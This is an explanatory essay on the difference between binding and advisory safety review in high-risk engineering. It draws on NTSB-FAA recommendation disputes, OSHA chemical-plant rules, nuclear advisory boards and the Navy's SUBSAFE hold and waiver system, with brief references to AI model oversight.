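# Binding and Advisory Safety Review in High-Risk Engineering

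## What gives a safety recommendation force

In a safety review, someone examines hazardous engineering work and judges whether it is safe enough to go ahead. Navies review submarines, space agencies review launches and regulators review nuclear reactors. AI companies now review frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A review usually ends in a recommendation, which states what the reviewer thinks someone should do, change or stop for safety.

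Whether people act on a safety recommendation depends partly on the rules that surround it. A recommendation is advisory if the people in charge may lawfully decline it, and a finding is binding if they may not set it aside by their own choice. Much real practice falls between the two, and most arguments about safety review are about where it should fall.

### Reviewer, decision-maker and the people at risk

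The reviewer can be a single engineer, an outside inspector or an internal panel such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The decision-maker is the person or body that can let the work proceed, such as a plant manager, a mission director or a chief executive. The people who bear the risk, such as the operators on shift, the crew or nearby families, usually have no say in either the review or the decision.

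Chris Johnson's handbook chapter *Recommendations* describes how this division of labour typically works in aviation, maritime and nuclear investigations. The investigator makes a recommendation to the statutory body that commissioned the work. That body must either accept it and ensure that the change is made, or explain why not. Whatever the formal rules, a recommendation needs an addressee to have force. Johnson warns that if the investigators do not settle who is supposed to act, organisations may end up passing the recommendation back and forth.

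The decision-maker also formally accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place, but often other people are exposed to it. Those people sometimes have a limited power to refuse. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), a ruling that protects US workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. But that right covers only the worker's own duties, so a manager who can find a replacement can continue the operation.

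### One sticky valve, five sets of rules

In a hypothetical case, a chemical plant has been idle for routine maintenance and is due to start on Monday. On Thursday an engineer tests a relief valve, which lets gas escape when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, and finds that it may stick. If it sticks shut during a pressure surge, the vessel can burst. She recommends replacing the valve before the plant starts, but a new one will take a week to arrive, and the plant manager has a customer waiting. The versions of this case that follow differ only in the rule governing her recommendation.

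The weakest rule is plain advice. On Friday the manager can study the engineer's memo, skim it or leave it unopened, and if he does nothing, the plant starts on Monday and he has broken no rule about her recommendation. But overruling someone means understanding her recommendation and proceeding against it, so a manager who never opened the memo has not overruled the engineer.

A decision-maker with a duty to reply must answer the recommendation, usually in writing and by a deadline, but need not adopt it. In a well-known US example, *Title 49* of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to tell the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, whether he or she will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all, with reasons for any refusal. Under the same rule, the plant manager would only have to note the deadline on Friday. He could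 start up on Monday and send a well-argued refusal weeks later. Even the Board's 30-day deadline for urgent recommendations would fall long after the start.

If he never answers, not much happens under the transport version. According to the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, a recommendation without an adequate answer keeps the label "Open—Await Response". The section of the Code that creates the duty to reply sets no penalty for silence. The duty can still embarrass someone into acting, but for a decision as near as Monday's, it only has force if the reply is due before the start.

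The next degree is refusal on stated grounds: the decision-maker may decline a recommendation only for reasons on a list, and has to put the reason on record. The nearest real model comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator. Plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals must have a team study what could go wrong. Under OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the employer must then resolve the team's recommendations "in a timely manner" and document how. An OSHA enforcement directive, which the Alaska Department of Labor's *PD 24 04* reproduces, counts a recommendation as resolved if the employer has "justifiably declined" it. The employer needs adequate evidence for at least one of these:

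- the team got important facts wrong in its analysis;
- neither the employer's own workers nor those of its contractors need the change to stay safe and healthy;
- another measure would give enough protection;
- the recommendation is infeasible.

"The customer is waiting" is not on the list. So on Friday the manager has to find a ground and some evidence for it. Perhaps the engineer tested the wrong valve. Perhaps a second relief valve on the same vessel can carry the whole load, which would count as another measure. Infeasibility looks harder to argue, because a replacement that takes a week is slow, not impossible. (The ground about workers is an odd one. It leaves out the neighbours, so on its wording an employer could decline a recommendation that protects only people beyond the fence.)

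If the manager does nothing, the recommendation stays unresolved and the company is eventually in breach. That may take a long time, since in the same directive OSHA expects employers to complete most such actions within one to two years. The list of grounds is also enforcement policy and not part of the regulation, and OSHA only recommends that the employer set out the justification in writing. The directive therefore constrains what the manager can say much more than what he can do in the next few days.

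A hold, also called a veto, is a reviewer's power to keep work from proceeding until the reviewer is satisfied. The US Navy's certification of submarines rests on a power of this kind. To start the plant on Monday under a hold, the manager must find a valve sooner, offer the engineer some other protection that satisfies her, or go to whoever has authority to lift the hold. If he does nothing, the plant stays cold. A hold therefore puts the burden of persuasion on the manager, whereas the weaker rules require the engineer to win an argument before Monday to stop the start.

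Few holds are absolute, because most systems allow a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed although a safety requirement is not met. Unlike a plain overruling, a waiver requires somebody to name the unmet requirement and sign for the residual risk. If the manager can sign his own waiver, the engineer's hold is in effect only advice. To prevent this, some organisations create a technical authority, an engineering line separate from the project's management that controls the technical requirements and any waivers from them. At the plant, that might be a chief engineer who isn't responsible for the delivery date.

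The strongest form is a legal order, a command from a court or regulator with penalties for disobeying it. Open Casebook's *OSHA Enforcement* notes that under the US workplace-safety statute, the agency decides whether to ask a court for an order shutting down a dangerous operation. Neither the engineer nor an inspector who agrees with her can issue one. Once an order exists, the manager must comply or challenge it through the proper channels. If he does nothing, the plant stays shut, and if he starts it anyway, he is in trouble with a judge as well as his boss. The company cannot revoke a court order the way it can revoke an engineer's authority to place a hold.

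The problem with a court order is the time it takes. For an order to arrive by Monday, someone has to tell the agency on Thursday, the agency has to be convinced, and a court has to act over the weekend. Inside the company, one person can impose a hold by withholding a signature.

### What US rules would really require of the valve

Real cases mix these degrees. OSHA's chemical-plant rule covers relief devices by name and sets a binding requirement based on their condition, whether or not anyone has made a recommendation. If a deficiency puts a relief device outside its acceptable limits, the employer must correct the deficiency either before further use or "in a safe and timely manner" while taking whatever steps are necessary to keep the operation safe.

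Much depends on whether "may stick" means "outside acceptable limits". The employer makes that judgement first, so the manager and the engineer are back to the same argument.

OSHA requires a pre-startup safety review only for new facilities and for modified ones when the change is big enough to alter the plant's recorded safety information. At a new facility, the employer must have resolved or implemented the hazard team's recommendations before startup. The requirement does not cover a plant restarting after ordinary maintenance, like the one in the example.

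A hazard also doesn't automatically require a shutdown. In the directive that the Alaska Department of Labor reproduces, OSHA considers a site where a fire in one process could spread to its neighbours and there is no land for moving them apart. OSHA says the employer need not shut down, and could instead add gas detection and water deluge systems, keep smaller inventories, or move non-essential staff away. The employer may not leave the hazard uncontrolled or take credit for a safeguard that doesn't work. Replacing the valve and staying shut were therefore probably never the only options. Running at lower pressure with a proven second valve might meet the legal requirements and also satisfy the engineer.

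### Whether the review must happen, and whether its result binds

A safety review is mandatory if law or regulation requires it, and voluntary if the reviewed organisation chooses to undergo it and may end it. Whether anyone has to obey the findings is a separate question. For example, the employer at a US chemical plant must carry out a hazard study but may decline the team's recommendations if it has a good enough reason.

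All four combinations exist. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses an example of each while looking for precedents for an oversight board in a hypothetical US government AI project. One example involves METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

| | Binding result | Advisory result |
|---|---|---|
| **Mandatory review** | Nuclear Regulatory Commission reactor licensing | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board |
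| **Voluntary review** | Toyota's andon cable | METR's testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models |

A voluntary arrangement can bind everyone below the level of the person who can end it, but nobody at or above that level. For example, anyone on a Toyota production line may pull the andon cable to stop production, and the line's supervisor must accept the stop. But Toyota's management adopted the system and could drop it.

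The five degrees of force concern only the columns of the table. Plain advice and a duty to reply are advisory, while holds and legal orders are binding. Refusal on stated grounds is partly both, since the recommendation binds the decision-maker until one of the listed grounds applies and is advisory from then on. How strongly it binds in practice depends on who judges whether the ground is valid, and it binds only weakly if the manager is the sole judge.

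### Why formal force and influence come apart

Formal authority alone does not determine whether a manager follows a safety recommendation. An engineer with no formal power may have every recommendation followed because the manager trusts her judgement, or because he worries that a lawyer could use her memo against him after an explosion. In a well-run plant, managers probably follow safety advice almost always.

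A high acceptance rate does not necessarily show that a reviewer has influence, because reviewers adjust what they ask for. Johnson's *Recommendations* contrasts the US Army, which tells its investigation boards not to let existing budgets weigh too heavily on what they recommend, with local hospital reporting schemes that deliberately "target the doable". The hospital schemes should see more of their recommendations adopted, but that would be little evidence of their power. Johnson does not dismiss these schemes, which kept introducing safety improvements for over a decade on volunteer effort. But a reviewer who recommends only what the manager already meant to do will have a 100% acceptance rate. Measuring influence properly requires knowing what the decision-maker would have done without the recommendation, which people rarely write down.

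Advice also fails, sometimes even when the people ignoring it are risking their own lives. Johnson describes US Army safety messages that warned against using unvented heaters in unventilated spaces. Many soldiers kept using them inside tents, and several died. These soldiers both made the decision and bore the risk, so a separation between those roles can't explain why the advice failed. Johnson uses the case to show the danger of very general warnings, which leave readers to work out whether the warning applies to them.

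A reviewer who has the power to place a hold may never use it. Stopping a plant is conspicuous, and the engineer has to go on working there afterwards. The closest evidence in Hastings-Woodhouse concerns dissent channels, the formal routes by which staff at some US agencies can object to a decision. Fear of retaliation has often kept staff from using these channels, and retaliation has occasionally followed, although most of the agencies forbid it. She suggests letting a surrogate speak for the objector, who can then stay anonymous. People who hesitate to file an objection presumably hesitate more to halt work, though she did not measure this.

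An unused hold is hard to interpret. Perhaps nobody dared to use it, or perhaps the manager ordered a spare valve months ago because he knew the engineer could stop him.

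## Recommendations that must be answered but may be refused

Since 1975, Congress has required the US transport department to answer the NTSB's recommendations, so there is half a century of evidence about the effects of requiring a reply. Most of the Board's aviation recommendations go to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the department's aviation regulator.

### Lap children, from crash to closure

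In July 1989 United Airlines flight 232 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, while attempting an emergency landing, and 111 of the 296 people aboard died. Four small children were travelling on adults' laps. FAA rules allowed this for children under two, but one of the four was 26 months old and should have had a seat. The parents had instructions to put the children on the cabin floor and hold them there while bracing. Three parents later reported that they could not hold on to their children. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), which retells the case, a 23-month-old died. An 11-month-old survived because a passenger heard her crying and went back into the fuselage before fire consumed it.

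On 30 May 1990 the NTSB sent the FAA Safety Recommendation A-90-78, which asked it to require infants and small children to ride in approved child seats during takeoff, landing and turbulence. The NTSB recalled in its letter that two infants and a small child had died in a 1978 crash at Portland, Oregon, and that it had then asked the FAA to speed up its research so that it could make a rule sooner.

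The U.S. Code requires a reply that accepts all or part of a recommendation to include a proposed timetable. But accepting means only that the Secretary intends "to carry out procedures to adopt" the recommendation. For the FAA, that usually means starting to write a regulation, which can take years and may not produce a final rule. In 2024, Congress added a requirement that the Board post every recommendation and reply in a free online database. The Secretary also reports to Congress each year on recommendations about airlines, listing those accepted but not yet carried out, the reasons for any missed deadlines, and those refused in the past year.

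In September 1992 the FAA issued a rule that made airlines *permit* approved child seats but did not require anyone to use one. In November it told the NTSB that it disagreed with recommendation A-90-78, which asked for such a requirement. By March 1993 the NTSB had replied that this was not acceptable. An infant later died in a US Airways crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, when the mother lost her grip, and the NTSB put the issue on its "most wanted" list, according to the trade outlet AIN (2007). Parents could still fly with an infant on their lap when the NTSB closed A-90-78 after five years. According to NTSB slides, it did so in May 1995 and issued a new recommendation, A-95-51, which again asked for a requirement.

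The Board tracks all this with a set of status labels. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions* defines about fifteen, of which these matter most:

| Label | When the Board uses it |
|---|---|
| Open—Await Response | Automatically, when it issues the recommendation |
| Open—Acceptable Response | The recipient plans something that would comply once finished |
| Open—Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the Board still hopes to change its position |
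| Closed—Acceptable Action | The recipient has finished an action that complies |
| Closed—Reconsidered | The recipient refused, and its reasons convinced the Board |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action | The recipient refused, and the Board has no new evidence and sees no use in writing again |
| Closed—Superseded | A newer recommendation deals with the same problem better |

These labels are the Board's published opinion of the reply and do not change what the recipient may lawfully do. That opinion can change considerably while practice on aircraft stays the same. The NTSB's *Disposition of Safety Recommendation A-95-51* (2004) shows this happening with the second child-seat recommendation. In October 1995 the Board labelled it "Open—Unacceptable Response" because the FAA had offered an education campaign instead of a rule. In 1998 the FAA asked the public for comments on a possible rule, and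 the following year the Board changed the label to "Open—Acceptable Response". The label stayed the same while the FAA drafted the rule. In January 2004 the FAA told the Board that it was dropping the rule and would run an education campaign instead, and in August the Board voted to return to "Unacceptable".

For more than four years, the official record listed the response as acceptable, although airlines did not have to put infants in seats. In 2010 the Board still described the exception allowing infants on laps as a problem.

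### Why the regulator declines

The Board cannot write the rule itself because Congress gave it a different job. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, describes the NTSB, which she chairs, as an independent agency that investigates accidents and establishes their facts and probable cause. It makes sense to keep this work separate from regulation, because an agency that wrote the safety rules would sometimes have to investigate whether one of its own rules had helped cause a crash.

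The FAA can write safety rules, but it has to justify their cost. *Barriers*, a chapter of a 1998 National Academies report on aviation safety, explains how this worked at the time. Law and executive order required the FAA to weigh the cost of a new rule against the dollar value of its benefits, and the Department of Transportation valued each life saved at $2.7 million. At that value, a rule that cost $100 million a year and whose only benefit was saving lives would have had to save about 37 people a year to break even. Until shortly before then, the FAA could not adopt a recommendation unless it could document that the benefits exceeded the costs. The NTSB had no such constraint on what it recommended.

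The dollar figure is long out of date, but the asymmetry remains. Randy Babbitt, who ran the FAA from 2009 to 2011, told Featherston, Sterman and colleagues for *Up in the Air* that any rule the FAA proposes has to go to the White House budget office with a cost-benefit analysis. *Up in the Air* also reviews the correspondence on aviation recommendations where the Board had judged the FAA's response unacceptable. It found references to cost-benefit analysis in at least 29 cases and the word "cost" in 90.

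In 1998 the National Academies found that the FAA often took five to ten years to revise an airworthiness standard, and that more than 300 rules and proposals were waiting for action. This was partly because drafts went back and forth between the FAA, the transport department and the budget office, and an official who disliked a draft could return it for more study. Companies that might have made an improvement voluntarily often waited too, since a later rule could force them to redo the work.

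On child seats the FAA had a better argument than expense. It relied on a 1995 report to Congress which concluded that if parents had to buy a ticket for a child under two, some families would drive. Driving is more dangerous than flying, so the FAA expected the rule to kill more people than it saved. Suppose the seats would save *s* lives a year, *n* family trips would move from air to road, and each of those trips would cause *r* extra expected deaths. The rule saves lives overall only if

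*s* > *n* × *r*.

Very few infants die in airline crashes, so *s* is tiny, and the answer depends heavily on *n*, a guess about how parents respond to ticket prices.

The NTSB disputed the FAA's guess that families would drive instead. It said in 1995 that the FAA had worked from incomplete information, and in a later analysis it objected to cost-benefit calculations that predict future accidents from such small historical numbers. The Board added that more than 95% of the people in US airline accidents between 1983 and 2000 had survived, so how passengers are restrained matters more than the public tends to think. The survival rate is a good reply to anyone who thinks a child seat is useless in a plane crash, but it doesn't show that families won't drive. When the Board voted in August 2004, it listed the driving question among those still to be settled.

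This looks like a real disagreement about safety, with poor data on both sides. The duty to reply at least made the FAA put its argument in writing, so the Board could challenge its assumptions. Without that duty, the FAA could have kept the same view to itself.

Recipients who can act without a regulation sometimes find recommendations easier to adopt. After investigating a small-aircraft accident, the Board made recommendations to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, and others. The company could act without anyone putting a monetary value on lives saved. It revised its maintenance manual so that mechanics treat a particular lock ring as a single-use part, and in April 2026 the Board closed three recommendations as adequately addressed, as the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* records.

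### What the acceptance figures measure

Two counts of the FAA's record are available, and they measure different things.

*Aviation Safety* (1996), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, examined significant recommendations that the FAA had received from 1990 to 1994 from the NTSB, the transport department's inspector general and the GAO itself. The FAA had generally agreed with them and had implemented 64% by October 1995. Its first replies to the NTSB almost always arrived on time, which is the easiest part of the duty to check. But most of those replies gave no estimated date for finishing the work, although the statute requires a timetable whenever a recommendation is accepted.

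The auditors then checked what had actually happened with seven NTSB recommendations. The tracking systems listed five of them as closed because the FAA had implemented them, but for four of those five, someone, usually an airport, still had work to do before the original problem was fixed. Seven is a very small sample, so I would not turn this result into a percentage.

The Board's own labels can mislead in the same way. In 1993 it asked the FAA to forbid two people from sharing a seat belt designed for one. The FAA reported in 1996 that a new rule would stop an adult and a child from doing so, and in 1998 the Board labelled the recommendation "Closed—Acceptable Action". In March 2009 a private plane crashed at Butte, Montana, killing the pilot and 13 passengers, seven of them children. The passengers had only nine seats between them. When the NTSB asked about the rules afterwards, the FAA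 confirmed that people on private flights could still share a seat and a belt. (The Butte crash was not survivable, so belts would not have changed the outcome there.)

For the more recent count, Featherston and colleagues, a team of reporters, worked with a journalism centre at Indiana University to analyse the Board's database records for 2000 to 2025. In that time the Board issued 1,752 aviation recommendations and sent 1,396 of them, about 80%, to the FAA. The Board had closed nearly 25% of the recommendations to the FAA as unacceptable or marked them as superseded by a newer one. Another 187 were open. About a third of these were labelled "Unacceptable Response", and fifteen had been open for more than ten years.

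As a refusal rate, the 25% is too high in one respect and too low in another. The Board can supersede a recommendation while judging the recipient's response acceptable, so some of the 25% are not refusals. But the figure also leaves out roughly 60 open recommendations where the Board was already unhappy with the answer. The FAA did not adopt all the rest, which include open recommendations and could include some that the Board withdrew or that events overtook. The FAA told the reporters that it agrees with the "vast majority" of the Board's recommendations. That is compatible with these numbers, because agreeing is the first step of a process that may take a decade.

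A rate also gives every recommendation the same weight, so revising one page of a manual counts as much as fitting new equipment to thousands of aircraft. It can also count partial adoption as a failure. After a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 and 49 people died, the Board sent the FAA eleven recommendations, and the FAA carried out most of them. The Board closed two as unacceptable because the FAA had applied the changes to commercial airlines but not to other kinds of for-hire flight, even though the changes protected most passengers.

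Counting deaths after a refusal does not solve the problem either. Since 2016 the Board has asked the FAA to require flight data recorders and monitoring on all charter and similar flights, and it has repeated the request five times. Featherston and colleagues found that at least 19 people had died in the accidents that led the Board to repeat it. But recorders help prevent crashes by letting operators notice bad habits beforehand, if someone studies the data, and nobody can say how many of the 19 that would have saved.

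### ADS-B In and the appeal to Congress

If the FAA keeps declining a recommendation, the Board can ask Congress to order it to act. This can be difficult, as the dispute over a cockpit traffic display shows.

Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) Out transmits an aircraft's position to controllers and other aircraft. ADS-B In receives those transmissions and shows the pilot nearby traffic. Aircraft in busy US airspace must carry Out but need not carry In. The Board has pressed for both since February 2008, when the FAA was writing its rule for Out alone, according to The Air Current. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* notes that the Board asked again in 2021, after a collision near Ketchikan, Alaska.

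On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet had no ADS-B In. KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* reports that the helicopter was flying without ADS-B Out for security reasons, although it was only on a training flight. The NTSB (2026) nevertheless concluded that working ADS-B In would have given both crews more time and helped them find each other.

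The Board's final report, released in February 2026, made 33 recommendations to the FAA and eight to the Army, according to AvBrief's *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops*. One of them, A-26-31, asks the FAA to require ADS-B In, with an audible alert, wherever it already requires ADS-B Out. The Board also named the FAA's failure to implement earlier recommendations, including those on ADS-B In, as part of the probable cause of the collision, a finding that an investigator inside the FAA would have had difficulty writing.

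This time the FAA formally agreed, telling the Board that it "will initiate rulemaking" and that legislation in Congress might dictate the timing or the approach. That reply satisfies the FAA's duty to respond, but it leaves the agency free to take as long as it has with other rules, which is one reason the victims' families went to Congress.

The Senate had already unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025. The bill would have required ADS-B In on commercial and military flights in busy airspace. The Pentagon then withdrew its support because of what the bill would require of military aircraft, and the bill failed in the House by one vote, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. Some lawmakers had other objections, including cost and a view of ADS-B In as "emerging technology", according to AVweb's *NTSB*, a news story about the Board's criticism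 of the House's rival bill.

In February 2026 the NTSB reviewed the introduced version of that rival bill, the ALERT Act, clause by clause and found that much of it turned the Board's recommendations into further recommendations. On ADS-B In, the bill required certain aircraft to carry equipment "capable" of receiving the signals, which is weaker than requiring pilots to have it working. Outside the airspace around larger airports, the duty applied only to turbine-powered civil aircraft. A negotiating committee would work out the rule on collision technology, and the FAA would have to follow the committee's recommendations. For controller training, the bill set up a working group whose recommendations the FAA could decline if it sent Congress a report. The Board approved of some sections, including one on limiting arrivals at Reagan National in half-hour periods. For ADS-B In, it suggested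 that Congress order the FAA to carry out the Board's recommendation and cite it by number, as Congress had done after the investigations of Boeing's 737 MAX.

The House passed the ALERT Act in April 2026, and negotiators spent the following months on a compromise. On 17 November, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced an agreement in principle to mandate ADS-B In on civil aircraft. AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle* reported that the lawmakers did not yet have bill text, and Cantwell said there was no deal on the military provisions. Those provisions were still unsettled in early December, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*.

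ADS-B In is still only a recommendation, more than eighteen years after the Board first pressed for it. If the bill passes, the FAA will still write the details, but it will no longer be able to decline on the ground that the benefits don't cover the costs, because Congress will have made that judgement.

### Reactor advice before anything has gone wrong

The NTSB can support its recommendations with wreckage from an accident, but a committee that reviews a nuclear reactor before it runs has only calculations and doubts. A decision-maker who wants to build can answer that later work will resolve the doubts.

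This is roughly what happened with Fermi 1, an experimental fast-breeder reactor that a group of companies wanted to build on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from Detroit. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed nuclear power, asked its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards for an opinion. The committee reported in June that there was not enough information to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The committee had no legal standing and could only advise. In August the Commission issued a construction permit anyway, on condition that the companies resolve the safety questions before the reactor operated. It also kept the committee's report from the public.

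The Commission's position was defensible because a permit to build is not a permit to operate, and the companies would need a further safety finding before they could start the reactor. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), the Supreme Court accepted that reasoning and upheld the permit. Justice William O. Douglas argued in dissent that once a company has spent millions on a reactor, momentum favors the company over the public. His point applies to most staged reviews, since each approval makes the next refusal more expensive.

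Fermi 1 got its operating licence, and in October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The committee was fair to say that people did not yet know enough about how such a reactor would behave, but the accident did not prove it right, because it had not predicted a loose plate.

Congress reacted to the permit long before the accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 wrote the committee into law, required it to review applications to build or operate power reactors, and made its reports public except for classified material. The Commission could still overrule the committee, but no longer in private, and it could not skip a review because it expected to dislike the result.

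The committee now advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing in 1975. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 told the Commission to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the minimum required by statute, and to limit its licensing reviews to issues that are truly novel or noteworthy. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the committee keeps its legal duties, including the one Congress wrote into law in 1957. A good working relationship with the regulator would not have given the committee this protection. Its power to take up other questions is less secure.

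### A second round at the nuclear weapons sites

The Secretary of Energy both operates and regulates the sites where the United States makes and handles material for nuclear weapons. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to give the Secretary independent advice, and it set more demanding requirements for replying to the Board's recommendations than for replying to the NTSB's.

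The procedure under the Atomic Energy Act runs like this:

1. The Board sends the Secretary a draft recommendation and allows time for comments.
2. It publishes the final recommendation, and the Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it in whole or in part. The Board may grant up to 45 more.
3. If the Secretary accepts, the department must produce a plan for carrying it out.
4. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the Board has 30 days to reaffirm the recommendation or revise it.
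5. The Secretary must then consider the matter again, make a final decision, publish the reasons and report to committees of Congress.

For an imminent or severe threat, the Board's recommendation also goes to the President, who makes the decision.

After an unsatisfactory answer to an NTSB recommendation, years can pass before the next exchange of letters. When the Secretary refuses a recommendation from this Board, the refusal starts a deadline. The Secretary can still reject the recommendation, but must refuse it a second time, in a response that Congress sees. Hastings-Woodhouse uses this Board as a precedent but proposes that Congress give the oversight board of a government AI project binding authority.

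A duty to respond to recommendations has no effect if the reviewer stops making them. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Organizational Assessment* (2018), which the Board commissioned, found that the number of letters, reports and recommendations the Board sent to the Department of Energy had dropped significantly over several years. The panel that conducted the assessment pointed to ageing buildings and plans for more weapons work, and concluded that the Board had underperformed, not that the sites had become safer. It found that the Board's members did not work together and had drawn their expert staff into their disputes. Three earlier reports, covering partly different members, had described the same kind of dysfunction.

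The department, which receives the Board's advice, also tried on its own authority to limit what the Board could examine. Its Order 140.1, issued in May 2018, made it harder for the Board's staff to get the information they needed. The order also redefined the "public" whose safety the Board was supposed to protect, and the panel judged that this sharply curtailed the Board's jurisdiction. Congress countered the order in the defence authorisation act for 2020, which requires the Secretary to give the Board prompt and unfettered access to sites, staff and information, and states that the Board's concern includes the people who work at those sites.

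### When only some reasons will do

The Energy Secretary and the FAA can refuse for any reason they are willing to publish. A US chemical company has less freedom to decline a recommendation from its own hazard study, because the OSHA enforcement policy that the plant manager faced in the sticky valve case accepts only four grounds: factual error, no need for the change to protect workers, an adequate alternative, and infeasibility.

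The regulation behind that policy, 29 CFR 1910.119(e)(5), governs what happens after the study. The employer must resolve the team's findings, document how it resolved them, draw up a schedule, finish as soon as possible, and tell the workers whom the changes may affect. The transport statute gives the public a searchable database but does not require anyone to inform affected workers, such as flight attendants. An OSHA inspector who finds that the employer declined a recommendation without adequate evidence can treat it as unresolved and cite the company, whereas the NTSB can only change a recommendation's label.

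Under this list, the FAA could not have refused the child-seat recommendation simply because the seats cost too much for the lives they would save, since expense is not one of the grounds. It might have tried to call the rule infeasible, but that would have been hard to defend when some parents were already using the seats. Its best chance would have been to cite the education campaign under the ground about another measure. For that it would have needed evidence that parents who heard the advice would buy the extra ticket. The Board asked for much the same evidence in 2004, when it said it wanted the campaign's effect evaluated.

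The FAA's most serious argument, that families would drive instead and more people would die on the roads, fits none of OSHA's four grounds for refusing a recommendation. A rule that limits the reasons for refusal can exclude good reasons that its drafters did not foresee. The NTSB's "Closed—Reconsidered" status covers this case because it applies when a recipient persuades the Board that the proposed action would not work or might create other problems. OSHA's list has no equivalent, so an engineer who believes that a recommended change would make the plant more dangerous has to argue that the team got its facts wrong.

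## Reviews that can stop the work

A US chemical company that declines a recommendation from its hazard study must justify the refusal, but it can usually keep the plant running in the meantime. A hold stops the work until someone settles the question. The US Navy built its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, around holds after losing a submarine whose faults an inspection had partly found.

*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), given to a committee of Congress, describes the submarine USS *Thresher*'s last stay in a shipyard. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints that would be under full sea pressure when it dived. Inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, and found that 14% were substandard. If the rest were as bad, more than 400 joints were defective. But the yard ran the tests on a "not-to-delay" basis, meaning they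 were not supposed to hold up the ship, and *Thresher* went to sea with the wider problem unresolved.

On 10 April 1963 *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause. The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room, and that salt spray then shorted out electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

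### From requirement to waiver

A single pipe joint is enough to show how a hold works.

1. Before work starts, the technical authority sets the requirement: what pressure the joint must withstand and how the yard must test it.
2. The yard makes the joint and tests it. The person who did the work signs a record of the result, which becomes the evidence.
3. A reviewer compares the record with the requirement and signs off if the joint passes. Nobody may start the next stage without that signature.
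4. If the record is missing or the joint failed its test, the reviewer refuses to sign. She has to name the unmet requirement, but she doesn't have to prove that the joint will leak.
5. The project's manager can have the joint repaired and tested again. If he thinks the reviewer has misread the requirement, he can appeal to a more senior engineer in the technical authority.
6. If the joint does fall short and he still wants to use it, he has to ask the technical authority for a waiver.

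The reviewer lifts the hold by signing to certify that the joint meets the requirement. If the joint does not meet it, the technical authority can lift the hold by granting a waiver. The engineer who grants the waiver acknowledges on record that the joint falls short and signs his or her name to the judgement that the risk is acceptable. On US submarines, waivers go into the same file as the test results, and the Navy keeps that file for the life of the submarine.

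### A narrow programme with strict evidence

The Navy created SUBSAFE 54 days after the loss of *Thresher* and issued its requirements that December. The programme aims to keep seawater out of the submarine and to make sure that the crew can recover if water gets in. It does not cover the submarine's ability to carry out its mission, and other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

The Navy applies the programme's strict rules only to the structures, systems and components that matter for flooding and recovery. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that this narrow scope makes the extra rigour more acceptable and practical. A reviewer who could stop a submarine for any reason would probably soon lose that power.

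Inside the boundary, the Navy certifies a submarine only on "objective quality evidence", its term for statements of fact about the quality of the work that are based on observations, measurements or tests and that someone else can verify. For a weld, this might include the welding form and the results of a test for hidden cracks. Sullivan explained that the Navy cannot certify a weld without this evidence, even if a skilled welder made it perfectly.

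This rule makes it much easier for a reviewer to refuse. A shipyard reviewer only has to point out that a test record is missing, without estimating the chance that a weld will fail. SUBSAFE does not accept probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate how likely an accident is, because people usually cannot verify them. By contrast, the FAA and the NTSB could argue for years about how many families would drive if infants needed their own airline seats, because both sides were guessing.

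The drawback is that a yard may have to redo a good weld because somebody lost the paperwork. Even complete records do not help if the requirement itself is wrong.

### Who has to agree before a submarine sails

The Navy divides authority over a submarine among three parties. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and quality. The technical authority sets the technical requirements and decides which design options are acceptable. A separate safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE, audits the work and can challenge the other two.

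The programme manager may choose only among options that the technical authority has approved. If the engineers approve two designs for a valve, the manager can pick the cheaper one, but not an even cheaper third design, even if he promises to monitor it closely. NASA (2002), which studied the programme to improve its own safety practices, described the position as "no certification, no submarine". It found that managers could not adapt a SUBSAFE requirement to their own project unless both the technical authority and the safety office agreed.

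When a new submarine is nearly finished or an old one is about to leave a major overhaul, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official for certification. Representatives of the technical authority and the safety office must attend and agree. Any of them can stop the process until the problem they raised is resolved. The first certificate allows only sea trials, and the Navy reviews the submarine again before permitting unrestricted operations. Many of the designers and senior managers join the trials, so they share some of the risk they have accepted.

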